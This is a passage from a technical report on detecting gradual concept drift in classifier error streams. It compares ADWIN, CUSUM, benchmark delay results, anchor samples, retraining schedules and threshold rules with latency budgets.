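2. Split the window into an older part of n₀ scores and a newer part of n₁, and take the difference between their averages. Do this for every possible split.
3. Compare each difference with a limit ε, which is larger when either part is short.
4. If a difference reaches its limit, raise an alarm, delete the older part and test the remaining window again.
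5. If none does, keep all n scores and wait for the next one.

The limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value. Define m by 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. If the mean has not changed, the two averages differ by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2mε²). The window has fewer than n splits, so allowing each of them a probability of δ/n keeps the total below δ. Solving for ε gives, up to constants that vary between versions,

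ε = √( log(2n/δ) / (2m) ).

Bifet and Gavaldà bound ADWIN's rates of false positives and false negatives. If the mean has been constant throughout the window, the chance of a false cut at any one step is at most δ. If the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose true averages differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN cuts it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The false-negative bound also covers gradual change, because Hoeffding's inequality does not require all scores in a part to have the same mean. But the bound applies only once the difference inside the window is large enough, and how long that takes depends on the slope, so it gives no limit on detection delay that holds for every ramp.

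Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, add that the original analysis is, strictly speaking, incorrect. One difficulty is that Hoeffding's inequality applies to a window chosen in advance, whereas ADWIN's window begins where its earlier cuts left it, and those cuts depend on the data. Allowing for every possible starting point as well as every split would avoid the problem but make the logarithm larger.

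ADWIN does much better than the fixed windows on the ramp from the worked example. Suppose 100,000 drift-free scores precede the ramp and δ is 5 × 10⁻⁷, small enough for the false-positive bound to guarantee a γ of a million. The split that shows the drift most clearly puts roughly the last two thirds of the ramp so far in the newer part. The expected difference between the means of the two parts reaches the limit about 7,800 observations after the onset, when the mean is 0.478. The false-negative bound requires a difference of twice the limit and applies after about 12,500 observations.

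This is slower than the 2,000 observations of the matched detector, partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible scores between 0 and 1, while the scores in the example have a standard deviation of only 0.10. Practical versions of ADWIN use a Bernstein bound, which uses the measured variance and would bring the first alarm forward to roughly 3,500 observations. Minato and colleagues note that River, a Python library for streaming data, runs ADWIN's test only every 32 observations by default. This can add a small delay, but it hardly matters on a ramp this slow.

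ADWIN detects the drift here because its window grows until something triggers a cut. Before the first alarm, the older part of the window still contains scores from before the drift, so it acts much like a fixed reference. In the example with windows of 500, by contrast, those scores are gone after two comparisons. If a ramp continues and ADWIN doesn't run out of memory, its window will eventually be long enough to detect the ramp.

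The first cut deletes the 100,000 quiet scores. ADWIN then compares one stretch of the ramp with another. Using the Hoeffding limit, it raises a new alarm about every 6,300 observations, or about seven alarms by the time the mean reaches 0.90. Each later alarm reflects a difference of only about 0.06 between the older and newer parts of the window. An operator who judges each alarm on its own sees a series of modest changes, and the window no longer contains the data that would show that the mean has risen by 0.50.

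This is not a defect for a learning system. Komiyama and colleagues study programs that repeatedly choose among options, such as advertisements, whose rewards change. These programs need a good estimate of the current mean. The study bounds the gap between ADWIN's estimate and the true mean for both abrupt and gradual change, where gradual change means that the mean moves by at most b from one observation to the next. A maximum slope is the right assumption for keeping an estimate close to a moving mean, but it does not limit how far the estimate and the mean can move together.

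### Drifts that cancel in every comparison

The detector misses the slow ramp because noise masks a real difference between adjacent windows, but other drifts produce no difference between the windows it compares. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, identify these drifts by assuming unlimited data, so that the distribution in each window is known exactly. Under this assumption, a drift stays hidden if and only if, in every pair of windows the detector compares, both windows have the same average distribution.

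A daily cycle shows how this can happen. Let the mean error score be 0.35 at night and 0.45 during the day, for twelve hours each. Every window of exactly 24 hours then contains the same mixture of scores, whenever it begins, so two such windows always look alike. Hinder and colleagues work out the hidden drifts for three common designs, each with a current window of length l that moves forward one observation at a time:

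| Reference | Drifts that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Sliding window of length l, just before the current one | Patterns that repeat exactly every l observations |
| Fixed initial window | Patterns that, after the initial window, repeat every l observations and average out to the initial distribution |
| Growing window that keeps all earlier data | Changes within the initial window only, followed by a constant distribution equal to its average |

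The table does not include a steady ramp. More predictions per hour would therefore help an operator detect the ramp with windows of the same duration, but not the daily cycle. The table assumes that the detector repeats its comparison at every observation. A detector that works in separate blocks, as in the example with windows of 500, also misses any change that averages out within a block.

In simulations, Hinder and colleagues built streams of 1,000 observations to match particular designs and ran each design 500 times with current windows of 100. On a periodic stream, adjacent sliding windows detected almost no drift. In nine runs out of ten, the smallest p-value in the stream was at least 0.27, when it should have been near zero. A fixed reference of 100 observations did no better, but a reference of 150 gave p-values near zero. The results matched the theory in all but one case.

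Such blind spots are narrow because they depend on exact window lengths, and Hinder and colleagues say that these streams may be numerically unstable. Combining detectors narrows the blind spots further, because a drift then goes undetected only if every detector misses it. For example, if one detector compares sliding windows of 24 hours and another compares sliding windows of 17 hours, the only patterns missed by both are those that repeat every 24 hours and every 17 hours, and therefore every hour.

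The same theory lets an operator choose which changes to ignore. Water companies can look for leaks through changes in pipe pressure, but pressure also varies with demand, which differs between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. In Hinder and colleagues' test on such a network, comparing consecutive one-day windows detected the weekends. Comparing one-week windows mainly detected the leak, because every full week contains the same mix of days and nights.

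### Harmless change and the fixed baseline

The best argument for a moving reference is that slow changes, such as seasonal ones, rarely trigger alarms. The error score that varies between 0.37 in summer and 0.43 in winter is an example. A frozen sample of 500 summer scores differs from the winter scores by 0.6σ, more than twice the alarm limit in the worked example, so the operator can expect alarms every winter. At one prediction a minute, however, the seasonal change never exceeds about 0.0000036σ per observation. Adjacent windows of 500 scores therefore differ by less than 0.002σ, or 3% of a standard error, and the seasons cause practically no alarms.

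But a harmful ramp of the same slope would also go unnoticed, and in a year it would raise the mean by 1.9σ, from 0.40 to 0.59. A detector with a moving reference ignores slow change, which is sensible for seasonal variation but wrong for a sensor that is wearing out or an adversary who changes the data slowly. The data in two adjacent windows can't distinguish these cases, so the operator needs other information to know which slow changes are acceptable. With a fixed baseline, the operator at least has to consider which ones are.

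### Keeping an anchor sample

An operator can run two comparisons side by side. One compares new data with the moving reference, so it responds to fast changes and ignores seasonal ones. The other compares new data with an anchor, a frozen sample from a period the operator trusts, so it detects slow changes once they have added up. By the rule for combined detectors, the pair misses no more changes than either comparison alone.

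The second detector adds its own false alarms, but compensating for them slows detection only slightly. If each detector has a γ of two million, together they produce about one false alarm per million observations. For the detector matched to the ramp, doubling γ adds about 30 observations to the delay of 2,000.

The anchor should be large, because any error in its average affects every later comparison. The average typically differs from the true mean by 0.045σ with 500 scores and by 0.01σ with 10,000. In the worked example, the larger anchor lowers the alarm limit from 0.25σ to 0.18σ, so the ramp crosses the limit in the fifth window instead of the sixth.

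Where no frozen sample can stay valid for long, older reference windows are a compromise. *The Window Dilemma* mentions a method by Lazarescu and colleagues that keeps several reference windows of different sizes, but the age of the windows matters too. On this ramp, the expected difference between two windows of 500 observations grows by 0.0001σ for each observation between their centres, so it passes the limit once the centres are about 2,500 observations apart. A detector whose reference is always 50,000 observations old would detect any lasting ramp steeper than about 0.000005σ per observation, but it would still miss slower ones.

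When data varies by season, the operator needs more than one fixed reference sample. The operator can keep a fixed sample for each month and compare every January with the first trusted January, though this takes a full year of good data to set up.

A frozen sample of scores does not help much if the classifier keeps learning. Minato and colleagues studied such a classifier, a forest of decision trees. Routine learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the extra errors that a change had caused, and replacing outdated trees accounted for most of the small remainder. On simulated financial data, a CUSUM-type monitor applied to the forest's errors detected none of 1,080 changes, but it detected 913 when the forest had no internal drift detectors.

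The less adaptive forest was up to about 24 percentage points less accurate after a severe change, which is a serious loss if users depend on its predictions. An operator can avoid most of this loss by serving users with the adaptive classifier and running a frozen copy on the same cases only for monitoring. The copy's errors then show how far conditions have changed since the original release. The operator still needs the adaptive classifier's error log to judge the current service. Minato and colleagues have not tested this arrangement, and they name gradual drift as a gap in their experiments.

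The operator may have to replace the anchor, for example after an approved change to the product. If the operator replaces it ten times, and each time the shift from the current anchor is below 0.2σ, the replacements can hide a total shift of almost 2σ. The anchor has then become a slow moving reference. To prevent this, the operator can record the difference between the old and new anchors at each replacement and add up the differences. The sum estimates the total shift from the original mean, with some sampling error. If each new anchor serves as both the end of one difference and the start of the next, the errors of the anchors in between cancel, and with anchors of 10,000 scores the standard error after ten replacements is about 0.014σ.

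## Measured delays on gradual drift

Most of the delays given so far come from formulas or simulations with independent scores and a detector that knows something about the drift. Benchmarks instead run detectors on the errors of trained models, usually at the default settings of a software library. Experimenters mostly create the drift themselves, because measuring a delay requires knowing when the drift began.

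Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this kind in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* They generated three synthetic data sets with ten random seeds each and spread the drift over 500 to 20,000 observations. They left a detector out of the gradual test if it missed any of the ten abrupt drifts in a data set. This excluded DDM and EDDM, two popular detectors that monitor a classifier's errors, which missed every abrupt drift. Among the remaining detectors, latency hardly changed when the drift was spread over fewer than 10,000 observations.

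The study measured latency in batches, so a latency of zero means only that the alarm came in the same batch as the onset. At drift widths of 10,000 and 20,000, the false-positive rate of the error-based detectors rose to as much as 1.0, which means an alarm in every batch that was supposed to be free of drift. The width of a drift can't affect the data before it, so the drift had probably already begun in those batches. If so, some of the false alarms were early detections, and the reported latencies are too short.

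### Ten thousand streams with a known onset

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) counts delays in single observations. Farran trained a neural network on a synthetic regression task and ran eight detectors on 10,000 test streams, each with 2,500 observations before the drift onset and 2,500 after. Seven of the detectors come from the River library and ran at their default settings.

The eighth, PITMonitor, is Farran's own. The network predicts a probability distribution for each outcome, and PITMonitor records the probability the network gave to values at or below the actual outcome. It ranks each of these probabilities among the earlier ones and bets that the ranks are not uniform. Like the betting monitors described earlier, it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, here to 5%.

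The streams contain three kinds of drift. The abrupt drift affects all inputs at once. In the "slow gradual" drift, each of the first 500 observations after the onset comes from the old or the new distribution with equal probability. The local drift affects only some regions of the input space and expands in three steps.

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm before the onset | Delay, abrupt | Delay, slow gradual | Delay, local | Local drifts missed (share of all streams) |
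|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 | 0% |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 | 0% |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 | 41.5% |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 | 68.8% |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 344 | 562 | 1,759 | 7.1% |
| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 15 | 46 | 586 | 0.1% |
| KSWIN | 97% | 16 | 172 | 656 | 0% |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 | 0% |

In the slow gradual drift, half of the observations come from the new distribution for the first 500 observations after onset, and all of them do after that. PITMonitor took 2.5 times as long to detect this drift as the abrupt one, and HDDM_A took 2.8 times as long. These ratios do not carry over to ramps, because the stream changes in two jumps rather than steadily.

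PITMonitor's delay also grows with the length of the quiet period because, like Liu and colleagues' detector, it divides its stake among all possible onsets. The share for an onset at observation 2,500 has to grow by a factor of about 125 million to trigger an alarm on its own, which takes 18.6 units of evidence. The evidence also weakens because PITMonitor adds each new observation to the sample it compares later ones with. Farran therefore warns that a drift after a long stable period may go undetected.

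The test was harder for DDM, EDDM and the two HDDM detectors than for the others. These four accept only a record of right and wrong predictions, so Farran counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded the median error in training. About half of the predictions therefore counted as wrong before any drift, and such a record is noisiest at that error rate.

### Why ADWIN took 27 observations both times

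ADWIN's delay is the same for abrupt and slow gradual drift, probably because River's version runs its test only every 32 observations. Minato and colleagues split the resulting delay into a wait for the next test and the observations that the test itself requires:

delay = (c − 1 − (n mod c)) + d.

Here c is the interval between tests, n is the observation at which the drift begins, n mod c is the remainder when n is divided by c, and d is the statistical part of the delay. With c = 32 and n = 2,500, the remainder is 4 and the wait is 27. Farran's figure therefore equals the wait for the first scheduled test, which leaves d = 0.

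The second test comes 32 observations later. Because the average rounds to 27, at least 98% of the alarms must have come at the first test. Both drifts were evidently large enough for ADWIN to detect by then, even when half of the new observations still came from the old distribution. ADWIN may well be slower on the gradual drift, but a test every 32 observations is too infrequent to show it.

This explanation is an inference, but a separate result supports it. Minato and colleagues ran ADWIN on simulated financial series in which drift began at observation 4,000, a multiple of 32. The formula gives a wait of 31 observations, and the average delay was 31 in all three versions of the series. When ADWIN tested after every observation, the average delay was 9.

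The interval adds at most 31 observations, but that would use up more than half of the operator's deadline of 50.

### Averages that leave out the failures

The delays in the table are averaged only over streams where the detector raised its first alarm after the onset. They exclude streams with an earlier false alarm or no alarm at all, and either exclusion can make a poor detector look fast.

Page–Hinkley, a variant of CUSUM, has the shortest average delay in the table, one observation after the abrupt drift. But at its default setting it raised a false alarm before the drift on 99.6% of the streams. The average therefore covers only about 40 of the 10,000 streams, and a detector that raises false alarms this often would probably have alarmed soon on those streams even without drift.

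On local drift, missed detections have the larger effect. HDDM_A's delay of 2,032 looks close to PITMonitor's 1,919, but HDDM_A missed the drift on 41.5% of the streams. The streams end 2,500 observations after the onset, so the delay for a missed drift would have been longer than 2,500. Counting each miss as exactly 2,500 gives a minimum true average delay, on streams without a false alarm, of about 2,240 for HDDM_A and 2,390 for DDM. If Farran had used longer streams, DDM would have caught some of the missed drifts late, and its reported delay would have risen with no change to the detector.

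Minato and colleagues use this kind of capped average to compare how quickly different classifiers adapt. Another remedy is to take the median over all streams without a false alarm. For DDM on local drift, this median is "more than 2,500", because DDM detected the drift on only about a quarter of those streams.

Many benchmarks nevertheless average delay over detected drifts only. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines delay this way and notes that the measure does not penalise missed drifts. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, give an example where this matters. They ran three detectors at default settings on one synthetic stream with gradual drift and varied the classifier whose errors the detectors monitored. A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and the adaptive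 version also replaces outdated branches.

| Classifier | Detector | Observations between false alarms | Drifts missed | Delay on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 40% | 518 |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 60% | 2,858 |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 70% | 2,689 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 20% | 603 |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 40% | 975 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 40% | 711 |
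| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 30% | 405 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 30% | 841 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | DDM | 23,130 | 80% | 358 |

The combination of detector and classifier with the shortest delay, 358 observations, also missed the most drifts. DDM's delay varies by a factor of 7.5 with the classifier, even on the same stream with the same detector settings. A published delay therefore applies to a detector paired with a particular classifier, and an operator using a different classifier can't rely on it.

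In their main experiment, Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 data sets with nine configurations of a simple classifier built for the purpose. The detectors generally scored worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. The score combines missed drifts, false alarms and delay, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from delay.

### Delays after calibration to zero false alarms

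The false-alarm rates in these comparisons differ widely. If false alarms came at a constant rate in Farran's streams, the shares in the table would correspond to a γ of about 450 for Page–Hinkley, 26,000 for DDM and 280,000 for ADWIN.

*What Changed?* calibrates the detectors to zero false alarms to remove this difference. It then evaluates them on fresh streams of 20,000 observations, with ten seeds for each type of stream. Any change is abrupt and occurs at observation 10,000, so the results show how much strict settings impair detection without the added difficulty of gradual drift.

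In SEA streams, the class depends on whether the sum of two features exceeds a limit, and the drift moves that limit. Minato and colleagues calculate that the standard SEA changes raise the error rate by only 0.085 to 0.21, so these shifts are fairly small.

| Detector | False-alarm rate at default settings | Delay on detected drifts at default settings | Result after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
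| ADWIN | 18% | 56 to 5,320 | Misses 60% of SEA drifts, as before |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 90 to 690 | Misses all SEA drifts |
| DDM | 65% | 21 to 660 | No usable setting |
| EDDM | 100% | none reported | No usable setting |

DDM and EDDM raised false alarms on stationary data at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley looks best at default settings, with an overall miss rate of 5%, but it cannot detect the SEA drifts at the threshold that eliminates its false alarms.

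Calibration on a few streams may not carry over to others. Once calibrated, the paper's reimplementation of WATCH, a monitor based on betting, missed three of five SEA drifts and detected the other two after 821 and 5,506 observations. Even at the highest threshold tried, one of its components raised false alarms on two of five new drift-free streams.

The paper's own detector compares windows of data directly and had no false alarms and no misses in 40 runs, with delays of 500 to 1,650 observations. By the paper's calculation, 40 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 9%. When labels arrived 1,000 or 2,000 observations late, this detector's delay rose from 1,300 observations to 2,300 and 3,300, respectively. The other delays in this section assume that labels arrive immediately.

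### Classifiers that correct themselves

Even with prompt labels and a well-chosen threshold, a monitor can miss a large drift if the classifier adapts first, as the forest of decision trees did in Minato and colleagues' study. In one test, an external CUSUM with a tolerance of 0.01 monitored the forest's errors. If the error rate jumps by 0.33 and stays there, the sum grows by 0.32 per case and reaches a threshold of 50 after about 156 cases. But the forest starts learning the new pattern at once, so its errors fall back to normal even though the change in the data is permanent. As they fall, the sum stops growing and then shrinks.

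In 100 runs with a jump of this size, the monitor detected none of the changes. It detected 18 when Minato and colleagues let the forest replace a tree only once, and 49 when they allowed no replacements. It missed the other 51 because the existing trees kept learning.

A larger drift can be harder to detect. With a threshold of 25, the monitor detected none of the jumps below 0.11, about 92% of those near 0.33, and only 4% of those at 0.50. The sum peaked at about 33 on average for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, but at only 19 for a jump of 0.50, because the forest corrected itself faster. A threshold of 8 detected most jumps above 0.15 but caused far too many false alarms when the classifier already made some errors before the jump.

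ADWIN largely avoids this problem because it compares windows instead of accumulating errors up to a threshold. It detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes in simulated financial data that the CUSUM-type monitor had missed. But the problem can return, depending on ADWIN's test interval. In a separate experiment, when the forest's internal detectors tested after every case and the external ADWIN monitor tested every 32 cases, the external monitor missed more than half of the jumps above 0.35. When both tested after every case, it missed fewer than 5% of the jumps above 0.30.

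Minato and colleagues worked mainly with abrupt changes, so the effect on gradual drift is less certain. In Iovine and colleagues' gradual stream, DDM missed 80% of the drifts with the adaptive tree and 40% with the ordinary one, as one would expect if adaptation hides drift. But the ordinary tree also led to far more false alarms, some of which may have been counted as detections. CUSUM, by contrast, missed slightly fewer drifts with the adaptive tree.

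On a real stream of insect-sensor data with one gradual transition, Page–Hinkley raised 86 alarms when it monitored the errors of the adaptive forest, compared with 7 when it monitored those of a single ordinary tree. Minato and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary tree replacements, since each new tree is undertrained and briefly makes more errors. With 86 alarms, one is likely to fall soon after the onset by chance, so a short measured delay would be weak evidence that the detector had responded to the drift.

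### Retraining on a schedule

If a classifier has already adapted, a missed drift may not reduce its accuracy. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) tested this in 3,933 runs by measuring accuracy after the drift instead of detection delay. The synthetic streams have 10,000 observations, with drift starting at observation 5,000. The drift is either abrupt, spread over 1,000 observations, or recurring, switching back and forth every 1,000 observations.

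Dasari compared three rules for retraining a linear classifier. One retrains on a fixed schedule, one when the recent error rate exceeds 27%, and one when ADWIN raises an alarm. Each rule can retrain 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and in the main experiments a new model goes into use 11, 105 or 520 observations after retraining starts.

When the classifier also learned from every case, ADWIN triggered an average of 0.96 retrainings per run under gradual drift and 1.1 under abrupt drift. In an initial series with three seeds, it triggered no retraining in any of the 27 gradual configurations. Having so few retrainings did not hurt accuracy. Averaged over all types of drift, accuracy after the onset was 77.2% with ADWIN and 77.4% without any retraining.

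The choice of rule mattered much more when the classifier stayed fixed between retrainings:

| Retraining rule | Accuracy after abrupt drift | Accuracy after gradual drift | Accuracy under recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Under gradual drift, the schedule beat ADWIN by 16.0 percentage points and the error threshold by 9.8. Under abrupt drift, it beat them by 9.0 and 8.6 points. Under recurring drift, the error threshold beat the schedule by 4.1 points. All of these differences except the last remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

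The two reactive rules failed for opposite reasons. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the drift, in response to noise. ADWIN used only 30% of its retraining budget under gradual drift. Dasari had tuned ADWIN's sensitivity on abrupt drift, so a more sensitive setting might have done better on the gradual streams, though with more false alarms.

A schedule also has a maximum wait that does not depend on the drift. With 20 retrainings in 10,000 observations, one starts at least every 500 observations, and with the shortest preparation time a new model is in service at most 511 observations after the drift begins. With a preparation time of 520, each retraining is still running when the next is due, so every second one is skipped and the maximum wait rises to 1,520. Under gradual drift, prompt retraining does not guarantee good accuracy, because the first new model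 may still be trained mostly on old data. A schedule also gives the operator no indication that anything has changed.

The evidence for schedules is good on synthetic streams but limited elsewhere. Dasari, the sole author, used only a linear classifier and assumed immediate labels. On recorded network traffic with gradual drift, the schedule reached 90.1%, compared with 77.1% for the error threshold and 76.6% for ADWIN, but this comparison covered only three stream configurations. On loan data, also with three configurations, the schedule led ADWIN by only 1.2 points on average.

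Faster detection does not always improve accuracy, because retraining can discard useful knowledge. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a detector with no delay and no false alarms may not give the best accuracy. On a stream of airline data, the paper's method of adjusting the alarm threshold reduced alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%.

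### From a measured delay to a deadline

A large benchmark can support a probabilistic latency bound for the drift it contains. In Farran's streams, PITMonitor alarmed within 2,500 observations of the onset in practically every run that had no earlier false alarm, even on local drift. About 9,600 such runs give good confidence that it would meet this deadline at least 99.8% of the time, given the same network, stream and drift.

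The result does not extend to smaller drifts. Changing only the drift type from abrupt to local raised PITMonitor's average delay from 77 to 1,919 observations. If its delay followed the inverse-square law for small shifts, an abrupt drift one tenth as large would take about 7,700 observations to detect, and most of the streams would end before the alarm. Repeating the experiment would make the estimates more precise but would not test any new drifts.

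Some benchmarks' scoring rules also cap the reported delay, however slow the detector is. Iovine and colleagues count an alarm as a detection only if it comes within a set number of observations after the drift's onset. They count a later alarm as false and the drift as missed.

A benchmark can disprove a claimed delay bound much more easily than it can prove one, because one late alarm is enough. *What Changed?* reports that ADWIN, at its default settings, took 5,320 observations to detect an abrupt drift, which rules out any smaller strict bound at those settings.

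## Direct threshold rules: what they guarantee and what they do not

No statistical detector can guarantee an alarm within a fixed number of observations of every change in a Gaussian mean. A direct threshold rule can give a strict bound on delay because it raises an alarm as soon as a measured value reaches a preset limit, without inferring whether the distribution behind the value has changed. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* gives the example of a safety system that reads the speed of a large spinning motor and stops the motor if the speed exceeds a safe limit.

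### The guarantee

The guarantee rests on four premises:

1. The system reads the value at least once every T seconds.
2. Each reading is correct.
3. Once the value reaches the limit, it stays at or above the limit until the next reading.
4. Comparing a reading with the limit and sending the alarm takes at most c seconds.

Suppose the value reaches the limit at time t. The next reading comes by t + T, and it is at or above the limit, so the alarm comes by t + T + c. If readings come every T = 60 seconds and processing takes c = 5 seconds, the alarm comes at most 65 seconds after the crossing. The proof doesn't use the earlier readings or the speed of the drift, so the bound is the same for a jump, a slow ramp and a path chosen by an adversary.

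The third premise fails if a temperature spikes for 20 seconds between two readings. A component that stores the highest value since the last reading solves this. Running totals, such as money spent or actions taken, satisfy the premise because they never fall.

The second premise is harder to guarantee. A sensor stuck at 70 °C never triggers an alarm, however hot the tank gets. The operator can treat a missing reading as an alarm, but detecting an incorrect one requires a second sensor or regular testing.

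A direct threshold rule's delay bound runs from when the value crosses the limit, not from when the drift begins. If a tank normally runs at 70 °C, its limit is 87 °C and it warms by 1 °C a month, the rule raises no alarm for 17 months and still meets its bound of 65 seconds, because it is designed to ignore drift below the limit.

### Hazards and noisy signs

The bound is useful when the rule directly measures the quantity that must stay within a limit, such as the temperature of a tank that would fail if it got too hot, the money a program has spent, the number of actions it has taken or the number of errors in a batch. When each reading is a noisy measurement of a hidden mean, the alarm still follows promptly once a reading reaches the limit, but the rule does not guarantee when a shift in the mean will produce such a reading.

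The same error count can be the hazard itself or evidence about an underlying error rate. If a contract requires a human to take over whenever a classifier gets more than 60 cases wrong in a batch of 100, the 61st error is the hazard, and a counter detects it with certainty. If the operator instead wants to know whether the underlying error rate has risen from 40% to 50%, the same threshold can take much longer to raise an alarm. At a rate of 50%, only about 1.8% of batches contain more than 60 errors, so the first alarm takes 57 batches on average, with no upper limit on the delay.

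The error log in the running example is of the second kind. Suppose the operator wants about one false alarm per million observations. A rule that uses only the latest score then needs a limit of 0.875, which is 4.75σ above the mean. The average wait for an alarm, in observations, is one divided by the probability that a single score reaches the limit. The last column of the table gives approximate delays for a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1σ, with the same false-alarm rate.

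| Shift | Mean rises to | Chance that a score reaches 0.875 | Average observations to alarm | CUSUM tuned to 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.50 | 0.009% | 11,300 | 24 |
| 2σ | 0.60 | 0.3% | 336 | 8.5 |
| 3σ | 0.70 | 4% | 25 | 5.2 |
| 4σ | 0.80 | 23% | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 4.75σ | 0.875 | 50% | 2 | 3.1 |

At one prediction a minute, 11,300 observations take nearly eight days. The direct rule is faster than CUSUM only for shifts of more than about 4σ. Even when the mean has reached the limit, the guarantee is only probabilistic, because each score has a 50% chance of falling short of the limit. The chance that 20 scores in a row fall short is about one in a million.

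Lowering the limit to 0.50 would give each score the same 50% chance of raising an alarm after a jump to 0.50. But 16% of the scores exceed 0.50 when nothing has changed, so the operator would get a false alarm about every six observations.

The results are similar under gradual drift. On the ramp with a slope of 0.001σ per observation, the limit of 0.875 triggers an alarm after an average of about 1,900 observations, when the mean is near 0.59. The detector that is given the slope takes 436.

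### The best rule for the first changed observation

A limit on the latest score is a one-sided Shewhart chart. Pollak and Krieger (2013), in *Shewhart Revisited*, show that for a given mean time to false alarm, this chart maximises the probability of an alarm at the first changed observation. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, proves the same under a stricter criterion that also assumes the worst possible observations before the change.

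The reasoning behind the log γ law also explains this result. At some moment, the chance of a false alarm at the next observation is at most 1/γ. If the drift begins then, only the new score carries evidence of it, so the decision is a test on a single score with a false-alarm probability of at most 1/γ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistical testing, the best such test compares the likelihood ratio with a limit. The Shewhart chart applies this test at every observation, so its chance of an immediate alarm is the same whenever the drift begins, and no other rule has a higher chance at its own worst moment.

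The operator does not have to know the size of the shift. For any upward Gaussian shift, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so a limit on the score is equivalent to a limit on the likelihood ratio. As Xie and colleagues note, the same chart is therefore optimal for all such shifts, whereas CUSUM has to be tuned to one of them.

For a jump of 1σ with γ = 10⁶, even the best possible rule has only a 0.009% chance of raising an immediate alarm, as the table shows. CUSUM has a much shorter average delay but an even lower chance of an immediate alarm, because when its statistic is at zero it would need a single score more than 12σ above the old mean.

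Moustakides shows that the two rules coincide when the shift is large enough that γ is at most 1/Φ(−δ/2), where δ is the shift in standard deviations and Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. For γ = 1,000, the shift must be at least 6.2σ, and the average number of observations to the alarm is then at most 1.001. For γ = 10⁶, the shift must be at least 9.5σ, or 0.95 on the scale of the error score, which is too large for a score between 0 and 1.

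Moustakides also considers data whose noise varies over time in a known way. If the operator's scores are noisier by day than by night, the optimal limits give the same chance of detection at every observation but make false alarms more likely by day.

Using earlier scores helps once the operator also accepts an alarm at the second changed observation. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, study success windows of any length. For a window of two, the rule with the best average success rate adds the likelihood ratio of the latest score to the product of the last two ratios, and compares the sum with a boundary that depends on the latest ratio. Longer windows require more memory, and the work of computing the exact boundary grows exponentially with window length. They also point out that the window is not a deadline for the alarm. An alarm outside the window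 counts as a miss, but it may still come arbitrarily late.

### A latency budget

An alarm helps only if somebody or something can act on it in time. The operator therefore needs the total latency from the crossing to the completed response, which has four parts:

- the sampling interval, because the crossing may come just after a reading;
- the wait for the data, such as a bill or a true label;
- the computation, including sending the alarm;
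- the response, up to the moment when the value stops rising.

Each part has to be a maximum, because an average would leave some cases uncovered.

For classifiers, waiting for labels is often the largest part of the delay. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reports that banks learn which card payments were fraudulent only after days or weeks, when customers complain, and that clinics may wait months or years for outcomes. In regulated institutions, slow approval of software changes adds to the delay.

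The limit has to lie far enough below the hazard to leave room for the whole budget. Let H be the hazardous value, r the fastest rate at which the value can rise, L_total the total latency and ε the largest error of the sensor. In the worst case, a reading is too low by ε, so the value can reach the limit plus ε before a reading is certain to show the crossing. From then on it can rise by at most r × L_total before the response takes effect. The highest safe limit is therefore

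limit = H − r × L_total − ε.

The next table applies this to three invented cases.

| | Tank temperature | Program's spending | Card-fraud losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard H | 100 °C | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fastest rise r | 2 °C a minute | $10 a minute | $20,000 a day |
| Sampling interval | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1 day |
| Wait for the data | none | 14 minutes | 30 days |
| Computation | 0.5 minutes | 1 minute | 1 day |
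| Response | 4.5 minutes | 1 minute | 1 day |
| Total latency | 6 minutes | 21 minutes | 33 days |
| Rise during the latency | 12 °C | $210 | $660,000 |
| Sensor error ε | 1 °C | none | none |
| Highest safe limit | 87 °C | $790 | $340,000 |

If fraud labels took 60 days, the total latency would be 63 days and losses could grow by $1.26 million in that time. No limit would be low enough, and faster computers would hardly help. The operator would have to reduce the daily exposure or find evidence that arrives sooner.

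The limit must also stay above normal values. If the sensor can read 1 °C too high, a limit of 87 °C avoids false alarms only if the tank normally stays below 86 °C. If the tank reaches 90 °C on hot days, the operator has to shorten the response or slow the fastest possible rise to allow a higher limit. If the response depended on a person who takes 30 minutes to arrive, the limit would have to be below 40 °C, so this tank needs an automatic shut-off.

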